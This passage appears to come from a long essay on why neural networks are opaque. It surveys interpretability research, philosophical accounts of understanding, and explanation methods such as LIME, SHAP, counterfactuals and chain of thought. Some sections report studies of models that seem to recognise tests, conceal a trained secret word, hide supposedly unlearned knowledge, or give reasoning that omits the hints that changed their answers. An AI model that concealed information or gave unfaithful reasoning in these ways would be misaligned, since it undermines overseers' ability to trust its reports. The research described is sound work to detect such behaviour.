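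The work is also slow. A trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking it takes longer. Anthropic estimates in its public summary of the research that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, while current models often produce thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. At two hours per prompt, one person would need about a year to study a thousand prompts and might get a satisfying account of 250.

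The error terms give some idea of how much a graph leaves unexplained. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, features and prompt tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the parts that mattered, but the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. The rest began in error terms, which nobody can interpret. In another case, someone disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its letters and capitals. Haiku refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

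Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model drew on that word. In simpler models, researchers already knew that this happens because certain components attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared.

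Anthropic's researchers have since made some progress on attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 questions with two answer options each, and it got them all right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, but the results suggest that at least part of the attention problem is practical.

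Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that even simple answers involve complex computation. They think a faithful description may require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The reason could be the formal limits on short, exact explanations, or that they have not yet found the right features. In one test, they looked for a feature that was active in all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during". There was none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. A better way to group such features could make the graphs much smaller.

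### Less ambitious goals and a return to neurons

Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

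This will disappoint anyone who hoped for complete explanations soon, but it is only weak evidence that they are impossible. Lindsey's main reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so engineers can learn less from what it writes and have more need to examine its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still count complete mechanistic understanding among six current research directions. They consider it unclear whether present methods can deal with dangerous failures that tests of behaviour miss.

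Other researchers have become more optimistic, because they doubt that concepts are as tangled as the theory of superposition implies. Cammarata argues that researchers misread their main evidence. In InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Engineers later changed the design of such networks to help the deep layers learn. With those changes, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, much of the apparent tangle came from flaws in one design and from weak tools, so that much of the opacity would be practical rather than inherent.

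*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of language model increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent. However, the post argues that such results depend on which prompts the researchers use. People want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in unusual situations, where a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not be simple.

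Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. These results help to show what models contain, but to explain an answer, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine.

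### Different mechanisms for the same behaviour

Suppose a bank's network approves applicants only if their income is high and their debts are low. It might have one unit that activates when both conditions hold. Or it might have one unit for "income too low" and another for "debts too high", and approve anyone who activates neither. Both designs make the same decision about every applicant, so nobody could tell from the decisions alone which one the bank has.

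This is a serious problem for replacement models, because they are trained to match the original's activations, not to use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph shows a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activate each other. With a cross-layer transcoder, these are all reduced to features in the first layer. The average path from the prompt to the answer has 3.7 steps in the first graph and 2.3 in the second, although both describe the same network answering the same prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a similar known problem with sparse autoencoders, whose features can change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

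Interventions can settle some of these disagreements. If the bank's engineers switch off a unit for "income too low" and the network then approves a poor applicant with no debts, they know which design it uses. In the Copenhagen case, researchers could suppress the features in a middle layer and see whether the later ones weaken. But the graphs currently predict the effects of such changes reasonably well for the next few layers and much less well after that. Two graphs can therefore both pass the available tests and still differ in the details. This limit looks practical, because more precise experiments could distinguish between them.

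Two accounts that agreed on the result of every possible intervention might be different descriptions of one mechanism. Researchers concluded something like this about the "Clock" and "Pizza" methods in networks that add numbers. An applicant would not need to know which description was true, since both would imply the same thing about what would have changed the decision.

### Labels that people supply

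Pafla and colleagues object that the concepts in these graphs come partly from the researchers, who decide which features belong together, where to draw the boundaries and what to call the result. Pafla and colleagues call these categories "ontological scaffolds" and warn that people may impose a category on a model and then mistake it for something they discovered there.

The Dallas experiment provides a partial answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of changing them, so the results could have shown a label to be wrong. If the features they called "Texas" had represented something else, such as large cities, replacing them with the "California" features would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

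Such tests can rule out a badly wrong label more easily than a slightly wrong one. One of the "Texas" features was most active on text about law and government in Texas, which made no difference to this prompt but could matter in another. Addition is the best place to see how common such errors are, because researchers can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Mistakes in labelling features for refusal are harder to find, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse.

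Pafla and colleagues are therefore right that a readable graph can reflect its makers' expectations. But people can correct a label when they have a good enough test, so this objection does not show that the opacity is inherent.

### Concepts that have no name

A network may also use a concept that people have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for such concepts. They also want new words for concepts that seem familiar. A model's concept of "sentiment", for example, may differ from ours, and using the old word encourages people to overlook the difference.

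One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word or token as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's list, leaving all other parameters unchanged. Each training example is a prompt containing the word, paired with a preferred response and a rejected one, so the word comes to stand for whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The model processes prompts without the new word exactly as it did before.

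They demonstrated this with two human concepts, using Google's Gemma model:

- *Length.* When they asked for responses in a range such as 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied. It complied much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on responses of the right length.
- *Diversity.* When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 69 per cent of the time after ten guesses. With a new word trained to ask for a different response, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

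These demonstrations show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model more reliably than ordinary instructions can. They do little to make the model less opaque, because the researchers already knew what they meant by length and diversity.

A third experiment went in the other direction. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own responses to each request, then trained a new word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense, and refused on safety grounds when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good. On average, Gemma scored responses of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

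People did learn from this that Gemma tends to score refusals low, but they could express it in words they already had. Hewitt and colleagues would reply that a single new word is easier to combine with others than a long description in old words. They accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. The new word is only a name for a list of numbers until people have learned from examples how to use it.

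Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. But opacity is not necessarily inherent just because people lack a word for a machine's concept, since four top chess players have already learned unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero.

### When a model writes the interpretation

If reading a graph takes hours, it is natural to give the work to another model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In each pair, a verbaliser turns an activation into a short English description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld report that the reconstructions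 captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, the descriptions suggested that early versions of the model were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt implied this. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. They could confirm this fault by checking the data, so the finding did not depend on the description being accurate.

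Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true. In an extreme case, the verbaliser could output "rain" whenever an activation represented Texas, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "rain" back into that activation, so the pair would get a perfect score for a false description. To prevent such a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised it for departing from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable but does not guarantee that they are accurate.

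Researchers can test a description better by editing it. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activations mentioned ending the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and applied the difference to Claude. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the description had captured something that affects the output.

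Other descriptions are harder to confirm. Some suggested that Claude believed it was being tested, though it had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the prompts were and found that the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way. The experiments support the claim that Claude distinguishes tests from real use, but not the more specific claim that it believes it is being tested.

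Automated descriptions can still reveal information that a model does not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to the differences between a model and a retrained version of it. This revealed the secret word that most of the retrained models had learned to conceal. But the method was worse than the best existing methods at detecting *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour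 more generally.

A model read the descriptions in the Qwen test, and in one of the main tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents read them while looking for a model's hidden flaws. The results show that the descriptions contain useful information, but the tests did not measure what a person learns from them. A person who reads a description gets a hypothesis, such as "the model has represented the state as Texas", without hours of work on a graph. If they then replace Texas with California and see "Sacramento", they have learned about as much as the researchers who traced the circuit by hand. Without that check, they are relying on a second opaque model and need to know how often its descriptions are right.

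Other models can also run the checks, which would make the descriptions more trustworthy, but people would still have limited time to read them. If a laboratory produced a million correct descriptions of a model's activations, a person reading one a minute would need about eight years of full-time work to finish.

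## Why having the information is not yet understanding

A reader who spent eight years on a million correct descriptions of a model might still not understand it. The loan network is a smaller example. Suppose the bank prints a complete record of how the network processed the refused applicant's data: the twenty inputs, all 12,301 parameters, the 12,100 products and the values that the 201 units passed on. A clerk who patiently reads the whole printout still cannot tell the applicant why the bank refused.

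### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is the case is largely a matter of what a person can do. On her account, as Beisbart summarises it in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a person must correctly believe that one thing explains another and must also have six abilities. The table compares two clerks on these abilities. One has the three-line loan rule and an applicant whose repayments would take 34 per cent of income, and the other has the network's printout.

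| Ability | Clerk with the rule | Clerk with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Yes | Yes, but the printout does not show whether an explanation in terms of debts or income is true |
| Explain the refusal in their own words | Yes | Only by reciting sums |
| Infer the refusal from the explanation | Yes | Yes, by repeating the sums |
| Infer the outcome if the facts were slightly different | Yes, at a glance | Only by doing new sums |
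| Find the right explanation for the refusal | Yes | No, because nothing marks which numbers mattered |
| Find the right explanation for a slightly different outcome | Yes | No |

Suppose the applicant earned €200 more a month. The clerk with the printout would have to redo the 100 multiplications that involve income, and then the 10,100 in the later layers, because any of the first layer's results may have changed. At five seconds each, this would take about 14 hours. The clerk would then have a new probability, but still wouldn't know how another €200 would change it.

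Reasoning backwards from an outcome to its reason is even harder. If the clerk with the rule hears that the bank also refused a man whose repayments would take only 25 per cent of his income, the clerk can tell that the man missed a payment in the past year. The clerk with the printout cannot do this, because a huge number of different applications could lead the network to the same output.

Henk de Regt, whose account Beisbart also uses, holds that people find a theory intelligible only if they can see some of its consequences without exact calculation. By this stricter standard, working through the printout with 14 hours of arithmetic does not count as being able to answer what-if questions.

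Giving the applicant the whole printout would not explain the refusal by Beisbart's standard, which requires that an explanation contain no irrelevant information. Many of the 12,301 parameters probably made no difference to the refusal. The clerk has all the information needed for an explanation but still has to construct one from it.

A short, true explanation can also leave a person without understanding if it gives them too little information to answer further questions. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about how. This person knows the cause but could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption as large as Krakatoa's in 1883.

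### Learning from a partly false account

Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for opaque models, and proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. One of his examples is an underground map, which is easier to use because it distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but which still has to show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly.

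Páez's reason for giving up on truth is weaker than his proposal. He argues that training involves chance, and that a network's internal values are too numerous and interdependent for anyone to trace a decision to its causes. But chance in training affects how the parameters came about, not what the finished network does with them. Since he wrote, researchers have also traced parts of some decisions, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. True explanations of networks therefore seem possible, though hard to find. Páez is still right that people need simplified accounts, because even a true account must leave out most of the computation to be usable.

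In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses a similar idea to defend post hoc methods. Rudin and other critics complain that these methods produce rationalisations, because the simple model behind the explanation works quite differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but argues that people can still learn something significant from the explanations.

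His main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. For the refused applicant, it would work as follows:

1. Make many copies of the application with some of the facts changed, such as income or debts.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Report the linear model's weights as the importance of each fact.

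The report might state that every extra €100 of monthly income lowers the predicted risk by 2 percentage points, although nothing in the network calculates risk this way.

Fleisher compares this with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, where *R* is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No real gas is like that, but a student who learns the law can correctly predict that squeezing air into half the space at the same temperature will roughly double its pressure.

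He says such falsehoods help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp, they can signal that a factor hardly matters by setting it to zero, and they can remove factors that do matter but would hide the pattern people want to see. For example, biologists who study why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Removing the complications of real bat populations makes the long-term benefit of returning favours easier to see.

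LIME simplifies in all three ways, and it has revealed real faults. It showed that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. The developers could learn this from a linear model that barely resembled their network.

### Knowing where the account fails

Physicists know when to stop using the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 27°C, it gives almost the same pressure as the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. In a one-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives about 22.

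A refused applicant who reads LIME's report usually has no comparable knowledge. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 0.50. The applicant may work out that, at 2 points per €100, earning €1,200 more would lower the risk from 0.73 to 0.49. But if the network's prediction stops falling after the first €500, it will stay at 0.63 and the bank will refuse again. Páez quotes a warning from Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues that users must know "over which domain a model is reliable and accurate". Without that knowledge, an approximation may mislead them.

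The two audiences also interpret a factor set to zero differently. A physicist knows that the gas law ignores the attraction between molecules on purpose. An applicant who sees a zero beside the hour on the form will probably conclude that the hour never matters, although LIME has shown at most that it matters little for applications very like this one.

Fleisher claims only that post hoc methods can provide understanding in principle. He accepts that LIME and SHAP may identify different facts as the most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare for now. The problem of unknown limits is practical too. The bank can run its network on new copies of the application, find out how large a raise can be before the linear model becomes inaccurate, and state in the report that the figures hold only for raises of up to €500.

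There is also a limit to how false the account may be. Fleisher thinks people are owed the real reason for a decision that harms them, so if the bank tells an applicant that low income led to the refusal, that must be true. The bank may describe a curve as a straight line, but it may not give income as the reason if the time recorded on the form decided the outcome. This fits a view Páez reports, that an account can provide understanding as long as its central claims are true. Which claims are central depends on the question. The applicant needs the deciding facts to be right, while an engineer looking for a fault may need the shape of the curve.

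### Understanding the world through a model

The applicant wants to understand what the network did. Scientists who use a network usually want to understand something else, such as the weather or a disease, and understanding one does not guarantee understanding the other. If the bank changes the time on a refused application from 3.10 in the morning to noon and the predicted risk falls, it has learned that the time affects its network's prediction, but not that waiting until noon to apply would make applicants more likely to repay.

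Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty*, more than opacity, limits how well we can understand the world through a network. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

She begins with a simple model of segregation by Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of counter stand on a board, and a counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule allows a counter to stay where most of its neighbours are different. People can learn from this without following each move or knowing which program carried it out. The model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Researchers needed evidence about how real people choose where to live before they could claim that such preferences actually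 had this effect, and they tested this only many years later.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One tells melanomas from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why some moles need a biopsy.
- Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records, after training on more than 700,000 patients. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test reveals little about who will develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of disease.
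- A third guesses from photographs whether someone is gay. Given five pictures of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but some of its clues were grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

The networks are equally opaque, so she concludes that differences in the evidence explain why people can learn most about the world from the first and least from the third.

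Sullivan's comparison shows convincingly that evidence matters, but it cannot show that opacity is irrelevant, because she never varies the opacity. Beisbart repeats an objection he made earlier with Tim Räz, that her examples do not explain what actually brings a phenomenon about, as opposed to what could. Deep Patient may correctly predict that a patient will develop a disease, but the doctor will not understand why without at least finding out which entries in the record led to the prediction.

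Her third example also suggests that the two obstacles are hard to separate. People can reject the argument about hormones partly because they know a fact about the network, namely that it relied on grooming.

Sullivan moves somewhat closer to her critics in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Scientists build the relationships they want to study into many traditional models. With a trained network, they have to extract those relationships afterwards and check that what they extracted matches how the network works. Sullivan argues that the more harm a mistake could cause, the more outside evidence and transparency people should demand.

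### What a scientist would need

Beisbart asks what it would take for scientists to understand an event because a network predicted it. He imagines scientists who know how to train the network and what its inputs and outputs mean, but little about its inner workings. He sets five conditions:

- The network contains an explanation, for example one that includes a law, a cause or a mechanism.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
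- The scientists accept it.
- They have good reasons for accepting it.
- They can reason with it, which is where Hills's abilities come in.

Weather forecasting shows how demanding these conditions are. Scientists build traditional simulations from known physical laws, but Weyn and colleagues used almost no scientific knowledge when they trained 32 networks to forecast global weather. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European centre, and later networks have outperformed traditional models. But a user of such a network can say only that the coming weather depends on the present weather in the way the network computes. That may be true, but it is not recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. The network may contain one, but scientists can't reason with it until somebody finds it.

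Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then fitted formulas to its internal values and showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result is still evidence that scientists can meet his conditions, at least when they already know what kind of explanation to look for.

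He also considers letting scientists answer what-if questions by running the network. He objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, which returns to Teller's dispute with Tymoczko over the four-colour proof. His stronger objection is that the network may not contain an explanation, in which case the scientists would get correct answers without any reasons.

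Running a model repeatedly can still help to identify causes. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine learning model of the global temperature with and without the warming effect of human emissions, and only the run with emissions reproduced the observed rise. Beisbart points out that this method works only if the input being changed does not vary together with other causes that are missing from the data. The bank's experiment with the hour of application does not meet this condition, because people who apply at night may differ from other applicants in ways the form does not record.

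The dispute could be settled for particular networks. Suppose researchers discovered that the melanoma network relies on a pattern at the edges of moles that no textbook mentions. If dermatologists could then explain diagnoses that had puzzled them, Sullivan's critics would have a case where good outside evidence was not enough and looking inside the network gave people the understanding they lacked. Sullivan would need a case where people already understand a phenomenon through a network and learn nothing more about it by looking inside. Beisbart's conditions face a different test, because some scientists may run a weather network so often that they can anticipate its forecasts without knowing any explanation it contains. He grants that they have a general grasp of how the weather behaves, but not that they understand why a particular storm occurred. To defend that verdict, he would have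 to identify questions about the storm that someone with an explanation could answer and these scientists could not.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics has the clearest examples of people having complete information but little understanding, because a formal proof leaves nothing out. Each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule, and a program can check every step. Language models can write such proofs in formal languages like Lean.

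Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that people can gain mathematical knowledge from a proof-checking program even if an opaque model produced the proof and nobody could ever read it all. The program does what a human checker would do, and people can say at any moment which step it is examining and which rule it is applying. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, Duede and Davey compare relying on the program to relying on memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may rely on it without first testing their memory, unless they have a reason to doubt it. But a network that judges mathematical questions directly gives people only the kind of confidence that comes from a good track record, even if it has never made a mistake.

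This argument concerns knowledge, and a person can know that a theorem is true while having few of Hills's abilities. One example is the well-known puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could search every possible arrangement, find that none works, and produce a record for a checker to confirm. Anyone with that record knows for certain that the answer is no.

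A short argument also proves that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Someone who grasps this can immediately see that the same holds for removing any two squares of the same colour, and for a ten-by-ten board. Someone with only the computer's record would need a new search for each case.

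A formal proof helps answer some what-if questions. A mathematician can delete an assumption and run the checker to see which steps no longer work. But this doesn't show whether the theorem is still true for some other reason.

People can sometimes verify a machine's result themselves and still not understand it. In one problem, each point is a list of numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible without any three of them adding up to zero in every position (multiples of 3 count as zero). For lists of eight numbers, the largest known collection had 496 points until researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that search for larger ones. One of these programs produced a collection of 512. Mathematicians confirmed that the collection obeys the rule, but this does not explain why one that large exists. They can look for a reason by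 studying how the program builds it.

The length of a machine's proof is a poor guide to whether such a reason exists. The search through domino arrangements is very long and the argument about colours takes two sentences, but nobody could have inferred the argument from the size of the search. Duede and Davey note that nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem that people can check without a computer. Such a proof may not exist, or people may not have thought of the right idea yet.

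## What each kind of explanation tells its reader

A bank can send a refused applicant a short explanation, such as a score for each fact about them, a change that would have led to approval, a few similar past cases, or some sentences of reasons. It will not send a machine-checked proof or seven pages of parameters. The short explanations can all describe the same refusal accurately, but each answers a different question. An applicant who misunderstands which question was answered can form a false belief.

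Suppose the applicant earns €27,000 a year and has high debts. The network predicts a 0.73 risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the other eighteen facts stay fixed, and the prediction changes only when income reaches €30,000 or when debts fall from high to low:

| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €30,000 or more | 0.07 | 0.13 |
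| Income below €30,000 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The bank refuses only people who have both a low income and high debts. If the four groups are the same size, the average prediction is 0.30.

### A score for each fact

SHAP, the best-known feature attribution method, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's prediction of 0.73 and the average prediction of 0.30 among the facts about the applicant. It reveals the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages over the values of the facts not yet revealed. A fact's score is the average amount by which revealing it changes the prediction.

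Revealing income first moves the prediction from 0.30 to 0.50, the average of 0.27 and 0.73. Revealing the debts then moves it to 0.73. If the debts are revealed first, the prediction moves from 0.30 to 0.43, the average of 0.13 and 0.73, and revealing income then moves it to 0.73.

| Order | Added by income | Added by debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 |
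| Debts first | 0.73 − 0.43 = 0.30 | 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13 |
| Average (the score) | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The two scores add up to 0.43, the whole gap. Twenty facts can be put in about 2.4 billion billion orders, so software estimates the scores from a sample of those orders or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

Such scores can mislead anyone who uses them to predict the effect of a change, as the impossibility theorem for feature attribution shows. If the applicant paid off the debts, the network would predict 0.27 and the bank would approve the loan. But an applicant who subtracts the 0.18 for debts gets 0.55 and concludes that paying them off would not help. The score misleads here because SHAP splits the effect of the combination between the two facts and compares the applicant with an average person instead of with the same applicant free of debt.

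LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the application, comes closer to answering the what-if question. But Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that any linear approximation has difficulty when the effect of a change depends on its size or when inputs depend on each other. In an example they borrow, someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks of a bee. They would still think of a bee if it had three wings, since a bee can lose one, but two wings might suggest a fly. They would think of a spider only if the creature had eight legs and no wings, so no single number can measure how much the legs matter.

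Both difficulties affect the applicant. If LIME's copies change income by only a few hundred euros, the prediction never changes and income gets a weight of zero. If each copy moves one fact across its threshold, the weights correctly give the effect of each change on its own, a fall in risk of 0.60 for a higher income and 0.46 for lower debts. But an applicant who planned to do both would calculate an impossible risk of −0.33, while the network would predict 0.07.

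For images, attributions are usually heat maps. Suppose the applicant also uploads a photograph of a bank statement, which a second network reads. A common method calculates a slope for each pixel, which is how fast the predicted risk changes as that pixel gets very slightly brighter, and colours the pixels with the largest slopes red. The applicant might see red over a payment dated 3 March. This shows where the network was sensitive, but the applicant has to guess whether the date, the amount or the payee mattered. A slope also describes only the effect of tiny changes. The slope at the applicant's income of €27,000 would be zero, even though €3,000 more would reverse the decision.

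### The change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The bank runs its network on altered copies of the application until some are approved, then reports the one closest to the original: "We would have approved the loan if your income had been €3,000 higher." This statement is true of the network because the bank has run the network on exactly that application. Unlike the scores, it also gives the applicant a target.

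However, the sentence leaves out most of the table. Paying off the debts would have worked too, and the applicant might find that easier. To pick the "closest" copy, the bank has to decide whether €3,000 of income is a bigger change than, say, €8,000 of debt, and the network doesn't determine which is bigger. An unrestricted search might return the result that the applicant would have succeeded if they had been ten years older.

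Applicants may conclude that income alone caused the refusal, although the bank lends to people with the same income and low debts. They may also take the explanation as a promise that they will get the loan if they earn €3,000 more. But someone who changes employer to earn that money also resets their time in the job, which could be one of the eighteen facts that the explanation held fixed. The bank may also have retrained its network by the time they reapply.

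### Similar past cases

The bank could instead describe past borrowers who resemble the applicant. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe one way to find them, which uses the trained model to measure similarity. The bank would record the hundred values that the network's second layer computes for the applicant, compare them with those it computes for each past borrower, and pick the closest matches. The letter might describe three borrowers, two of whom defaulted.

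A bank can explain a predicted default by sending the applicant a letter describing three earlier borrowers whom the network represents in a similar way. The applicant can use these cases to challenge the prediction. If all three borrowers repaid, the applicant could reasonably ask why the bank expects a default. But the letter doesn't show what makes the cases similar. If all three borrowers worked in restaurants, an applicant who does too may blame the job, even though the network grouped the cases by low income and high debts. The bank also has to remove details that would identify its customers, which makes the real similarity harder to see. A similar case may also have had little influence on training, so it may not show where the network's rule came from.

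### Reasons in a language model's own words

Suppose the bank gives the application to a language model. The model can write a justification after its decision, or it can reason step by step before deciding, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Either way, the applicant gets fluent sentences, such as "the repayments would be too heavy for this income", and can ask follow-up questions. The text gives considerations that support the decision, but the applicant can't tell from it whether they produced the decision, as with the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings.

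People often treat such text as if it settled that question. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 38 per cent of research papers using chain of thought in medical AI, and 63 per cent of those using it in autonomous systems, treated it as a way to interpret the model.

Researchers can check whether a model's stated reasoning leaves something out by planting information that changes the answer. For example, they could add a note to a sound loan application saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model now refuses, and its reasoning covers income and debts but not the note, the reasoning has left out the information that changed its answer.

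Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test like this on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, like the manager's note. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

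A customer may see even less than this. In a keyword-based count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. If the bank forwards only the final answer, it leaves out the part most likely to contain the real reason. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That is too much variation to rank models with similar scores, but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger.

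Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times. Those arguments cannot both be the real basis of a consistent judgement about size. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that a model's explanation can also vary between runs on the same input. An applicant who asked twice might receive two different reasons for the same refusal.

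### Whether incomplete reasoning is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests are too harsh. Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, they say, since any short text has to leave out most of a network's computation. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the reasoning failed it. When they replaced failed reasoning with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. The written steps had therefore affected those answers even though they did not mention the hint.

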